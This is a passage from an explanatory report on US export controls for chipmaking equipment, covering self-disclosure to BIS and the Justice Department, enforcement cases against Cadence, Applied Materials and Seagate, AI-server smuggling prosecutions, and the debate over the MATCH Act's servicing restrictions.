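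Compliance manuals tend to understate the case for silence where a company has a real choice. Disclosure halves the base penalty in a non-egregious case, so if only that penalty were at stake, a company that put the chance of discovery below 50 percent would pay less on average by saying nothing. Disclosure is also certain to bring legal fees and a five-year review that may turn up other violations. OEE alone decides how much credit to give, and it can refer the case for prosecution. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke notes that BIS fined Exyte despite its disclosure, and considers fines more likely when a case involves semiconductors or the Entity List. It adds that companies may prefer to fix problems internally if BIS becomes harsher towards those that disclose.

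Many disclosed mistakes lead to no fine, while deliberate silence can increase the penalty. The toolmaker also can't get permission to service chamber B without telling OEE about the violation. If it resumes work without disclosing, it commits a new violation, this time knowingly.

The toolmaker also doesn't control whether BIS finds out. The broker, the carrier, a disgruntled employee or a rival toolmaker that services the same factory could report the move. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that penalties are rising and that pending legislation could raise them further. Higher penalties make a percentage reduction worth more. A supplier that has committed a significant violation will usually do better to disclose it.

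#### The Justice Department

If there are signs that somebody broke the rules deliberately, the company also has to consider disclosing to the Justice Department. *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures* (Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van, 2026) describes the department-wide policy on corporate crime issued in March 2026, which sets four conditions for a declination, meaning a decision not to prosecute. The company must have disclosed voluntarily, cooperated fully and fixed the problem in good time, and there must be no aggravating circumstances. The previous policy for export-control crimes normally offered such a company only a non-prosecution agreement, which usually comes with a payment and continuing obligations.

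Telling BIS alone may not be enough. Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) quotes the policy as generally excluding disclosures made only to regulators, though those made in good faith may qualify. Faegre Drinker's *The New DOJ Corporate Enforcement Policy* says potential export crimes should be disclosed to DOJ's National Security Division. If the toolmaker's lawyers find that a manager knew the chuck needed a licence and shipped it anyway, the company should consider notifying BIS and DOJ on the same day. If they find only an honest mistake, there is no crime to disclose, and they should record why the company went only to BIS.

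Fagell and colleagues doubted in April 2026 that the Justice Department's National Security Division would be lenient in ordinary commercial cases, because it might regard nearly every export crime as too serious. Its first declination, for the German company Bosch in June, is some evidence against that. The department's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* puts Bosch's unlicensed sales to Huawei at more than $70 million. But Bosch sold sensors and software, and prosecutors may treat help for an advanced chip factory more harshly. Holland & Knight (2026) report that Bosch also paid BIS about $36 million, even though BIS had halved its penalty calculation.

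A company that discloses too late for a declination can still get a non-prosecution agreement and a fine 50 to 75 percent below the bottom of the sentencing range. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) describes this outcome for Extreme Networks, which disclosed days before a journalist published the story. Neither that agreement nor Bosch's declination protects individuals, so a manager who made the decision may need a separate lawyer.

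#### Whistleblowers

An employee may have a strong financial reason to go to the government first. Mondaq's *DOJ Issues First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* puts the possible reward at up to 30 percent of the first $100 million in net forfeiture proceeds. A company that discloses after the whistleblower can still receive a declination, but only if it meets a deadline that runs from the employee's internal report. Fisher Phillips' *DOJ Provides Employers With Playbook for Avoiding Criminal Prosecution Through Self-Disclosure* says the company must disclose "as soon as reasonably practicable" and no later than 120 days after that report.

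BIS's voluntary self-disclosure rule has no such grace period. A company that plans its investigation around BIS's 180-day deadline could also miss the Justice Department's by two months.

#### Somebody else's violation

If the toolmaker had never shipped the chuck, it would have only the broker's violation to report. Companies may report other people's violations to OEE, but the EAR impose no general duty to do so. If a tip leads to enforcement, OEE counts it as a mitigating factor in any later case against the informant, even an unrelated one. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exporters Under Increasing Pressure to Disclose Violations* adds that a tip may earn a monetary award if the conduct also violated sanctions.

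A supplier that notifies the Office of Export Enforcement (OEE) of a violation may lose the customer and others who hear about it. It also needs advice on Chinese law, which restricts giving foreign law-enforcement bodies data stored in China. A supplier with a clean record that is willing to stop servicing the machine for good can reasonably refuse the work and keep its file on the matter without notifying OEE. A supplier that wants to resume service has to notify OEE.

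### From discovery to an outcome

In the Hefei case, with the chuck included, the timetable might be:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 24, 2026 | An engineer reads the number plate on chamber B and reports that the build record places it in Singapore. The hold that began on November 16 continues. |
| January 12, 2027 | The carrier's record confirms the unlawful move. The toolmaker tells the factory that it can't service the machine. |
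| January 15 | Lawyers find the unlicensed chuck. They see no sign that anyone knew it needed a licence, but keep looking. |
| January 20 | With senior management's approval, the toolmaker notifies OEE of the chuck and the broker's move. It asks for permission to service chamber B, naming the factory in the request. |
| March 24 | The 120 days from the engineer's report end. The lawyers need to have ruled out deliberate wrongdoing well before this, in case that report counts as a whistleblower's. |
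| July 19 | The full account is due, whatever has happened to the machine. |

Suppose BIS grants permission on May 10 but doesn't license the new software key until August 23. In May, the toolmaker can start the permitted work that needs no licence, but it can't supply the key until August. If the factory later wants an upgrade that the request didn't cover, the toolmaker has to ask BIS for permission again.

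The factory might instead give up chamber B. The toolmaker notifies OEE, gets the confirmation it wanted about the route and any payment, and ships the chamber to the United States. The platform and chamber A arrived lawfully, so the toolmaker can then repair them, subject to any licences needed for the parts and the key.

If BIS denies permission and the factory keeps the chamber, the toolmaker's refusal to service it becomes permanent. The toolmaker should keep the chamber's serial number blocked, because the next service request may come years later from a new owner who has never heard of the broker.

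## How enforcement has treated missed warnings

The best evidence of how BIS has treated companies that missed similar warnings comes from its settlement orders, which quote the companies' internal emails at length. Two recent cases involved very different mistakes. Cadence Design Systems kept selling to a customer that its own staff had good reason to connect with a listed university. Applied Materials knew who its customer was but misread the rules.

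### Cadence and its customer in Changsha

Cadence, a Californian company, sells software and hardware for designing chips and testing the designs before manufacture. BIS fined it $95.3 million in July 2025. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* (2025), Cadence's Chinese subsidiary made 56 sales and loans to a customer called Central South CAD Center (CSCC) between September 2015 and September 2020. They were worth about $45.3 million, of which roughly $32 million was for hardware and the rest for software and chip-design technology.

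CSCC was an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, which China's Central Military Commission supervises. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 for using American processors in its TianHe supercomputers. But BIS did not add the name CSCC until June 2022, so searching the list for that name during the sales would have found nothing. The goods themselves were not a warning sign either, because they were lightly controlled or EAR99 and needed a licence only because of who received them.

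The warning signs were in what Cadence's employees saw:

| Where the sign appeared | What it was |
|---|---|
| Customer database | CSCC's address was 54 Beiya Road, Changsha, which does not exist. The university has a 54 Deya Road on its campus. |
| Sales staff | In May 2015 one employee told colleagues to be careful about the customer's name and called the subject "too sensitive". Others addressed training invitations for CSCC staff to the university. |
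| Field engineers | Engineers supervised an installation at the university's north gate in May 2020. One technician described a site as a "military based campus". |
| Finance staff | CSCC had never supplied financial statements, and the credit agencies had no record of it. |
| Regional vice-president | He wrote in 2016 and 2017 that CSCC designed chips or systems for the TianHe supercomputers. |

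Most of these people seem to have considered only their immediate task. The finance staff, for example, wanted to know whether CSCC would pay. In April 2020 a credit manager reported that there was "literally nothing about them in English". A vice-president in finance suggested relying on the customer's payment history instead, and another $15.6 million of exports followed.

Cadence was able to stop shipments to CSCC. In August 2016 its regional vice-president complained that the company was losing business because it had refused to ship new hardware over a late payment. Cadence did not stop shipments because of the customer's identity until four years later.

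In January 2019, Cadence asked CSCC for a letter confirming that its transactions involved no prohibited use or user. Sales continued for another 20 months. The letter provided only the customer's assurance, while Cadence's own technicians could have told the compliance department where they had been installing the equipment.

Cadence's American lawyers found the connection in September 2020, when a change to BIS's rule on military end users led them to check customers more thoroughly. They put a hold on CSCC's account and ended the relationship. Cadence then agreed to assign CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that shared staff with CSCC and supplied processors for the TianHe machines. Between November 2020 and February 2021, Cadence transferred to Phytium software and design technology that CSCC had already received unlawfully.

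BIS charged that transfer as a separate violation of section 764.2(e), under General Prohibition Ten. The violation arose from the items' history, so it didn't matter that Phytium was not yet on the Entity List. The hold covered a customer's account but also needed to cover the items. Cadence was preparing to move hardware to Phytium too, until an internal review led it to put Phytium on hold on March 31, 2021, eight days before BIS listed the company. BIS charged the hardware plan as an attempt.

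The last three charges are more ordinary. Gaps in Cadence's systems let Huawei, SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron download its software after BIS had listed them. The customers could not use most of what they downloaded because Cadence withheld the licence keys, but each download was still an export.

Cadence admitted the conduct, agreed to two audits, and agreed to plead guilty to criminal conspiracy. The Justice Department's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025) puts the combined penalties and forfeiture at more than $140.6 million. This is less than the sum of the separate penalties because BIS credits half of its fine once Cadence pays the criminal fine.

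### Applied Materials and the route through Korea

Applied Materials makes ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. It used to ship the main modules from Gloucester, Massachusetts, directly to SMIC, China's leading chip foundry. In spring 2020 it began planning what it called a "dual-build" process, in which workers would start the modules in Gloucester and finish them in South Korea.

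On September 25, 2020, BIS sent Applied Materials an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for these exports to SMIC. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) quotes a managing director who wrote the next day that "we need to go into hyper drive" on Korea. In December, BIS added SMIC to the Entity List. Applied Materials applied for licences to keep shipping directly and expanded its Korean operation while it waited. It stood to lose $112–150 million a year in implanter sales, and one manager warned in January 2021 that competitors were "knocking on their door".

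The company's export system automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, but its trade-compliance staff lifted the block by hand whenever a shipment passed a checklist for "substantial transformation". The checklist relied heavily on the hours of labour in Korea. Staff believed that enough work there made an implanter foreign-made and took it outside the EAR, but substantial transformation is a customs-law test that the EAR don't use. BIS concluded that the machines were still American because workers had begun each one in Massachusetts to fill an order from SMIC, and nearly all the parts came from there.

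The hold worked, but the people authorized to release it applied the wrong test. An advisory opinion could have settled the question, but the order mentions no request for one.

In the Applied Materials case, BIS counted 54 unlicensed reexports between March 2021 and June 2022, plus two attempts, involving equipment worth $126,250,150. The fine was $252,500,300, twice the equipment's value, which BIS describes as the statutory maximum. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026) dates the announcement to February 11 and ranks the fine among the largest BIS has imposed. Applied Materials admitted the conduct and accepted two audits and a three-year denial order, which BIS suspended on condition that the company pay the fine and complete the audits. The compliance staff and executives responsible have left the company. According to Particle News,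 the company said the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed related investigations without action.

### Seagate's missing competitors

In the Seagate case of 2023, the warning was that competitors had stopped selling to the same customer. In August 2020, BIS extended its foreign direct product rule for Huawei to more foreign-made goods. Seagate's two competitors in hard drives stopped selling to Huawei, but Seagate announced in September that it would continue. According to the trade newsletter WTTL, Seagate then became Huawei's only hard drive supplier and signed a three-year cooperation agreement with the company.

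When both of a company's rivals give up a large customer just after a rule changes, the company should at least find out how they read the rule, though they may have withdrawn out of excessive caution or because they make their products differently.

BIS alleged that Seagate committed 429 violations involving about 7.4 million drives, according to JD Supra. The drives were worth about $1.1 billion. Seagate paid $300 million and, as the law firm Thompson Hine (2023) notes, admitted the conduct. The settlement also included several years of audits and a five-year suspended denial order.

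| | Seagate | Cadence | Applied Materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement | April 2023 | July 2025 | February 2026 |
| Goods | Hard drives | Chip-design hardware, software and technology | Ion implanters |
| Main conduct | 2020–2021 | 2015–2021 | 2020–2022 |
| Value | About $1.1 billion | $45.3 million, not counting the transfers to Phytium or the downloads | $126.3 million |
| Warning | Both rivals stopped selling to Huawei | Address, emails, site visits, no credit record | BIS's letter, then the Entity List |
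| Who saw it | Visible across the industry | Sales, service, finance and a regional vice-president | Senior executives and compliance staff |
| Response | Kept selling | Kept selling, then moved the items to a related company | Moved final assembly to Korea |
| Main charge | Breach of the foreign direct product rule | Acting with knowledge of a violation | Reexporting without a licence |
| BIS penalty | $300 million | $95.3 million | $252.5 million |
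| Penalty as a share of value | 27 percent | 210 percent | 200 percent |

### What drew a charge of knowledge

BIS charged Cadence with knowledge because the evidence connected its customer, CSCC, to a specific listed university. Employees had used both names for the same people and had been on the campus while the equipment was installed. The evidence for the transfer to Phytium was similar. One employee had called CSCC and Phytium "the same customer".

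BIS did not charge Applied Materials with knowledge, even though the company's emails showed that everyone involved knew BIS had restricted SMIC and that the machines were going there. Section 764.2(e) requires knowledge of a violation, and BIS accepted that the company had misunderstood the law and thought its Korean shipments were lawful. BIS instead charged it under sections 764.2(a) and (c) for unlicensed reexports and attempts. BIS made the same distinction in Cadence's order, where it used section 764.2(a) for the three customers' downloads.

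Being charged with the lesser-sounding offence did little to reduce Applied Materials' fine. Relative to the value of the goods, the fine was about as large as the one Cadence paid to BIS. A fine that high suggests that BIS treated the case as egregious and undisclosed. The choice of charge probably did matter on the criminal side, where prosecutors have to prove wilfulness. Cadence agreed to plead guilty, while Applied Materials settled only with BIS.

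No judge or jury tested the evidence in any of the three settlements. This matters most for the meaning of "knowledge". In its general allegations against Cadence, BIS refers to "awareness of circumstances that should have prompted further due diligence". That standard is close to carelessness and looser than the EAR's definition, which requires awareness of a high probability. The individual charges use the stricter wording. Because Cadence admitted the conduct, nobody had to decide whether the looser standard would have been enough, so the case supports that standard only as BIS's opinion.

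The settlement also leaves open how far BIS can combine what different employees saw. A credit manager who can't find a company online knows very little, while a technician at a military campus knows more but may never have heard of the Entity List. Cadence might have argued that no single person had put the facts together, although the regional vice-president's emails would have made that hard to argue.

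In the Applied Materials case, BIS relied on the fact that little or nothing in the implanters came from outside the Gloucester supply line. The order therefore leaves untested how much foreign production it would take for BIS to stop treating a machine as American. For example, it does not settle whether BIS would still consider a machine American if another toolmaker built it in Korea with 40 percent Korean parts.

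Companies also settle for reasons unrelated to the strength of the evidence. A toolmaker, for example, could face an active denial order if it fights and loses. A settlement order also condenses years of scattered emails into a few pages, which makes the warning signs look more obvious than they were to the people who received them one at a time. BIS does not publish comparable cases of customers who had odd addresses and no credit record but turned out to be honest, so nobody can use the enforcement cases to calculate how often such signs mean a violation.

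### Why the servicing flags are missing from these orders

Neither the Cadence order nor the Applied Materials order cites flag 22, on uncertain licence history, or flag 23, on altered equipment. The conduct in both cases ended before BIS wrote those flags in December 2024.

In both cases, the settlement came about three years and seven months after the last violation. At that pace, a case about a repair in December 2024 would become public in mid-2028. If BIS announces no penalties involving the two flags by the end of 2026, that would therefore be weak evidence that it doesn't intend to use them.

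Cadence comes closest to a servicing case. BIS quoted all of General Prohibition Ten, including the words "or otherwise service", but it charged the company with transferring the items. It used the service visits as evidence that Cadence had reason to know who its customer was when it made later sales. In December 2017, for example, a field technician received a work order to fix a hardware fault, and the contact person was a known university representative with a university email address. A service visit can therefore give the whole firm knowledge of its customer, even when nobody questions the repair itself.

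The Applied Materials case affects future servicing because the 54 implanters that reached SMIC through Korea are now connected with an admitted violation. Anyone who knows this needs BIS's permission to service them. The order lists five models and the shipment dates. If an independent repairer is asked in 2027 to service one of these models, delivered to SMIC from Korea in 2021, it would struggle to explain why it didn't ask how the machine got there.

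The same caution does not apply to every Applied Materials machine at SMIC. SMIC bought 180 of the company's tools between 2016 and 2020, and most did not need an export licence. Many are still running, and their parts now need licences because SMIC is on the Entity List.

The suspended denial order also defines servicing as "installation, maintenance, repair, modification or testing". BIS wrote that definition for one paragraph of the order, so it doesn't control the meaning of General Prohibition Ten. But it suggests that a toolmaker would be unwise to assume a test run doesn't count as servicing.

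### Prosecutions over diverted AI servers

In the AI-server cases, prosecutors have mostly alleged that people deliberately hid where servers were going, which is quite different from missing a warning.

In the largest of these cases, prosecutors in Manhattan charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two others in March 2026 with conspiring to divert American AI technology to China. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) puts the value of the alleged scheme at about $2.5 billion and its start at around October 2023. On December 8, the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against a fourth person, Shuwei "Sam" Shao.

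The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring* describes a separate case in which three people allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of AI chips from a California company and send them to China through Thailand.

| Defendant | Allegation or admission | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor | Conspired to break export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice | Pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 |
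| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw | Conspired to divert servers to China | Denies the charges and awaits trial |
| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang | Same conspiracy | Charged in March and again in December 2026 |
| Shuwei "Sam" Shao | Financed servers and coordinated their shipment to China | Charged in December 2026 |
| Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English | Conspired to smuggle AI chips through Thailand | Charged in March 2026 |

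Sun's guilty plea is a conviction and good evidence that a scheme existed, but it doesn't prove what anyone else knew or did. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports Liaw's denial, and a jury may have to decide between his account and the government's.

Prosecutors say that Shao used his own companies to conceal that the orders were for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and for customers in China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) adds that the conspirators allegedly passed inspections by showing replica servers after the real ones had left. If that is true, an inspector who only counted servers would have missed the replicas. A better check would have been to switch the servers on, read the chips' serial numbers from the machines rather than from labels, which can be faked, and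 compare their power use with that of real servers.

### Knowing about smuggling, and knowing about a server

On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had not previously acknowledged that such computers were being smuggled into China.

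Huang also said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting or would divert them. In a statement after the hearing, Nvidia said his testimony had made clear that the company complied with export laws. A Justice Department official told Newsweek the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

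These statements can all be true, because believing that smuggling happens somewhere in the market is different from knowing of a violation connected with a particular item. If that general belief counted as knowledge, Nvidia could hardly repair any server.

Suppose a supplier knows that smugglers have taken 200 of the 10,000 servers that contain its chips, but not which ones. When a data centre asks it to replace a faulty chip, the chance that the server is one of the smuggled ones is:

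200 ÷ 10,000 = 2 percent

That is not a high probability. Now suppose the request comes from a company that does not match the sales record, and that this is true of 90 percent of smuggled servers but only 1 percent of the other 9,800. The chance becomes:

180 ÷ (180 + 98) ≈ 65 percent

The numbers are invented, but a supplier that went ahead at 65 percent without asking questions would be in serious trouble if the server turned out to be smuggled. General awareness still matters because it makes an innocent explanation for a mismatch less likely. A supplier that has said publicly that smuggling happens can't easily claim later that it never considered the possibility.

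Huang's statement about what Nvidia believed doesn't quite match the legal test, because a sincere belief that a customer was honest might not be enough if the company had avoided finding out. BIS could also still bring a civil case despite the Justice Department official's statement.

Huang said diversion happens among a "customer's customer's customer", and told senators that the people renting out or reselling the chips often weren't Nvidia's customers. This fairly explains why a chip company may lack knowledge when it makes a sale. It is a weaker explanation when a chip comes back for repair, because General Prohibition Ten applies to the item no matter who holds it.

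The Megaspeed case shows how a general concern can become a concern about one customer. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Nvidia had put the company on a do-not-ship list, reportedly because Megaspeed wouldn't open some boxes. The December indictment does not accuse Nvidia or Huang of involvement in the alleged scheme. But a supplier with that much doubt about a customer should also hold repairs, replacement parts and software for the servers the customer already has. It should then trace any servers that have changed hands, because the new owner's name won't be on the list.

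Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool now helps verify the identity and location of its chips, although Huang said not every customer or country would accept it. Location data would make the distinction between general and specific knowledge much clearer. If a supplier can see that a server it sold to Singapore is running in Shenzhen, it has a red flag about that particular server.

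## Whether servicing should be judged case by case or banned

Under current US rules, suppliers may still service much of the chip equipment already in China. A supplier must stop if it lacks a licence the job requires, knows of a violation, or has not resolved a red flag. Each decision depends on what the supplier can find out about the particular machine and factory.

Congress is considering the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act), a broader bill that would restrict servicing by category, covering certain machines anywhere in China and nearly all machines at certain factories. The dispute is mainly about immersion lithography machines, which are DUV machines that print finer patterns by putting a film of water between the lens and the wafer. ASML supplied most of those in China.

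### What the MATCH Act would require

Members of both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* in April 2026. The original Senate text (U.S. Senate, 2026) restricts servicing in two ways.

The first is a set of "countrywide controls" on the most important equipment. Anyone exporting a listed machine to a country of concern (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea), or servicing one there, would need a licence, which the government would have a policy of denying. According to the Office of Rep. Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, the list would include at least immersion DUV machines and cryogenic etching machines, which cut deep holes in memory chips at very low temperatures.

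The second restriction applies to "covered facilities", which include every factory run by five Chinese companies: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. At these factories, the servicing restriction would cover any item that is, or could be made, subject to the EAR. A small Chinese firm making old chips could still have an ordinary etching machine repaired, but not an immersion scanner. SMIC could get neither repaired, even at a factory that makes only old chips.

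The Senate text exempts existing factories in China whose owners and ultimate parents are headquartered elsewhere, such as Samsung's plant in Xi'an. The countrywide controls cover exports and servicing, but the exemption mentions only "exports". On a literal reading, Samsung could import an immersion scanner but ASML could not repair it. The omission is probably a drafting mistake, since Asia Times describes the exception as covering both sales and servicing.

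#### The demands on allies

The Commerce and State Departments would have 60 days to list the covered machines and factories, and would immediately start pressing allied governments to adopt matching controls. After 150 days they would have to certify, for each allied supplier country, that it had complied or that diplomacy had failed. They could extend that deadline once, by up to 90 days. If the President signed the Senate text on December 20, 2026, the certification deadline would be May 19, 2027, or August 17 with the full extension.

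If diplomacy failed, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to the ally's equipment. The Senate text allows this for foreign-made items with any US content, or with chips presumed to be made using US technology. The text would also require a licence to service the equipment in a covered factory, whoever did the work. At present, a Dutch technician in Shanghai doesn't need BIS's permission to repair a scanner that is outside the EAR.

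#### The softer House version

The House Foreign Affairs Committee replaced much of the original bill before approving it by 36 votes to 8, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records. Freifeld, reporting for Reuters, described the main changes:

| | Original bill | House version, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machines | Countrywide restriction | Countrywide restriction |
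| Cryogenic etching machines | Countrywide restriction | No new countrywide restriction |
| Servicing at covered factories | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required, without a policy of denial |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days |

Tom's Hardware points out that the concession on cryogenic etching is narrower than it looks, because BIS already restricts those machines at advanced factories. The change to servicing is much more important. Under the House version, BIS would decide case by case whether to allow a repair at a covered factory, whereas the original bill would have banned such repairs.

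#### Where the bill stands

On December 9, 2026, the MATCH Act was close to passage but not yet law. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), drawing on the South China Morning Post and Bloomberg, reports that negotiators had included it in the annual defence bill they released late on December 8. The bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee on December 9 and then to both chambers for final votes. Shortly before the release, Senator Ruben Gallego had said the Act was too broad and might slip into 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

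Techkoll describes the negotiated text as pressing allies to stop servicing equipment at Chinese chip factories. That description could fit either the original policy of denial or the House's open-ended licence requirement. Suppliers should look for the servicing clause in the final version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) before cancelling or renewing contracts.

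### When one country's supplier must stop and another's may continue

The Netherlands and Japan already control some chipmaking equipment, mainly by listing particular items. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the Dutch government has restricted exports of some DUV machines since 2023. Van Gerven (2026) explains that these limits cover only part of ASML's immersion range. The 1 percent cap on improvements to machines already in China still allows ASML to maintain them.

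Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. Under an item-based system like this, a supplier checks whether the part or software it wants to send is on the list. Under American rules, the supplier must also ask what the factory produces. This difference helps explain the gap in allied controls that McGuire described to Congress.

If a Chinese-owned factory making 14-nanometre chips needs repairs to an American etching machine, a Japanese cleaning machine and a Dutch scanner, the American supplier has to apply for a licence that BIS will normally refuse. The Japanese and Dutch suppliers may be able to start work right away, as long as their own governments' lists don't cover the parts and none of the parts is subject to the EAR.

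The factory needs all three machines, so it can't make chips while the etching machine is broken. But it could buy a replacement from a Japanese toolmaker and sign a service contract with that company. The American restriction would then shift business to Japan without stopping production for long. American toolmakers complain about this imbalance, which is one reason the Act combines its restrictions with a deadline for allies.

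The same problem would arise if the Netherlands stopped servicing and Japan didn't. ASML dominates immersion lithography, but Nikon also makes immersion scanners. A factory could buy new machines from Nikon, but Nikon would be much less able to maintain a scanner that ASML had built.

### The case for a ban

Supporters of a ban point to China's dependence on foreign equipment. Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China couldn't make its own chips without these tools and probably wouldn't be able to for years. After delivery, a scanner needs replacement parts, calibration and software. If only a few companies can supply them, cutting off service could reduce the output of machines China already has, which a sales ban can't take back.

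This matters more because Chinese factories bought so many machines while they could. IO+, citing the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. It also reports that more than 300 are now thought to be running in Chinese factories, but doesn't say who made the estimate or how many are immersion machines. For comparison, ASML sold 279 DUV machines worldwide in 2025, according to *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

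Banning only new sales would leave all of these machines in place and make each one more valuable to its owner, who could no longer replace it. Restricting servicing would then be the main remaining way to limit what the factories produce.

The best argument against judging requests case by case is that a factory can switch an unaltered immersion scanner to more advanced work by exposing each wafer several times. Chinese engineers have made Huawei's Ascend processors this way. A technician could see a machine printing 28-nanometre chips and repair it in good faith, and the factory could start using it the next day for one layer of a 7-nanometre chip. Shipping records would not show this change, and red flag 23 covers only altered machines.

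Customers can also deceive an honest inspector, as in the alleged use of replica servers in the Megaspeed case. A factory has little need for replicas if it can control which rooms a technician enters. Under a categorical ban, the supplier would only have to identify the machine and the factory, not judge how the factory intends to use the machine.

A ban on servicing would make some decisions easier, but suppliers would still have to make inquiries. If ASML could no longer send a wafer stage to SMIC, a broker might order one for a factory in Singapore and forward it to Shanghai. Suppliers would need to worry less about what their technicians see in China and more about unusual parts orders from other countries.

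### The case against a ban

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, made two arguments for continued servicing at an event in November 2026. 王 (2026), in *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*, a report for the Chinese news site Guancha, quotes him as saying that servicing lets the original maker know accurately how its machines are running. He also said that if ASML left, someone would immediately start servicing the machines under another brand. He said this had already happened to some of ASML's peers, and that the factories using their machines went on running without the makers' service.

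The Guancha report's headline, that Chinese factories would run normally without ASML's service, goes a little further than Fouquet's statement that ASML's machines would not *necessarily* stop. Fouquet also has an obvious commercial reason to think a ban would fail.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the Act would speed up China's development of competing technology. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, also quotes Xiang Ligang, the head of an industry alliance, who expects China's lithography industry to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030. If he is right, a ban that starts in 2027 might have only a few years of full effect, though those years could still matter a great deal to a government worried about AI.

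Dassen's argument fits a ban on sales better than a ban on servicing. A factory that can't buy a new scanner has a strong reason to fund a Chinese one. If independent repairers could keep its old scanners running as well as Fouquet suggests, losing ASML's technicians would give it a much weaker reason. ASML can't easily argue both that a servicing ban would barely affect Chinese factories and that it would push them hard towards Chinese machines.

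According to IO+, critics also fear that a ban would encourage Chinese chipmakers to take apart, modify and copy the scanners they already have. A service contract gives a factory some reason not to do this, because ASML, which makes the scanners, might refuse to repair a dismantled machine. But a factory with 20 scanners could already take one apart and keep the other 19 under contract.

#### What ASML could lose

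The usual estimate of ASML's service revenue in China is $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year. TrendForce puts ASML's worldwide revenue from maintaining and upgrading installed machines at €2.762 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about €11 billion a year at that rate. China would therefore account for roughly a tenth of that revenue.

Losing sales of new machines would cost ASML more than a servicing ban. IO+ puts the total Chinese sales at risk at up to $9 billion, while the research firm Morningstar estimated €5–7 billion. Morningstar also thought ASML could sell most of those machines to other customers, because so many chipmakers want them. ASML could not replace lost service revenue in the same way, because that revenue comes from machines already installed in China.

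In 2026 China adopted decrees under which foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML might have to choose between violating American law by repairing a machine and violating Chinese law by refusing. A Dutch ban would give the company a clearer legal duty at home, but might not protect it in China.

#### The objection from allies

The Dutch government objects above all to the United States deciding what Dutch companies may do outside America. Stanciuc reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", and Prime Minister Rob Jetten said existing rules made the Act unnecessary. The European Commission has also objected to unilateral restrictions between allies.

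This objection has practical as well as diplomatic consequences. BIS can't inspect a service depot in the Netherlands without Dutch cooperation, and it relies on allied customs officials to notice diverted parts. The Senate sponsors seem to recognise the problem, because their text describes a diplomatic agreement with positive incentives as the best route to alignment. The 150-day deadline strengthens the United States' bargaining position, but if the talks fail, the United States will have to enforce the controls with less help from the governments best placed to do so.

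### How long can the machines run without their maker?

Little public evidence shows how quickly an immersion scanner deteriorates without ASML's support. The closest precedent is from October 2022, when American toolmakers withdrew staff from YMTC after BIS restricted US persons' support for advanced Chinese factories. YMTC did not collapse, and three and a half years later the Senate bill still named it among the companies trying to produce advanced-node chips.

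YMTC's case supports Fouquet's point that factories can survive without some of their suppliers. But it is weak evidence of what would happen if all of them left, because YMTC could still turn to Japanese, European and Chinese firms. The evidence also comes from a memory maker, and the machines whose makers withdrew were mostly for etching, deposition and measurement. A lithography scanner may be harder to maintain without its maker.

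A ban could also work slowly. Suppose 300 scanners are running, and each year one in ten develops a fault that only ASML can fix. After three years without ASML, the number still running would be:

300 × 0.9³ ≈ 219

If independent repairers learned to fix half of those faults, it would be:

300 × 0.95³ ≈ 257

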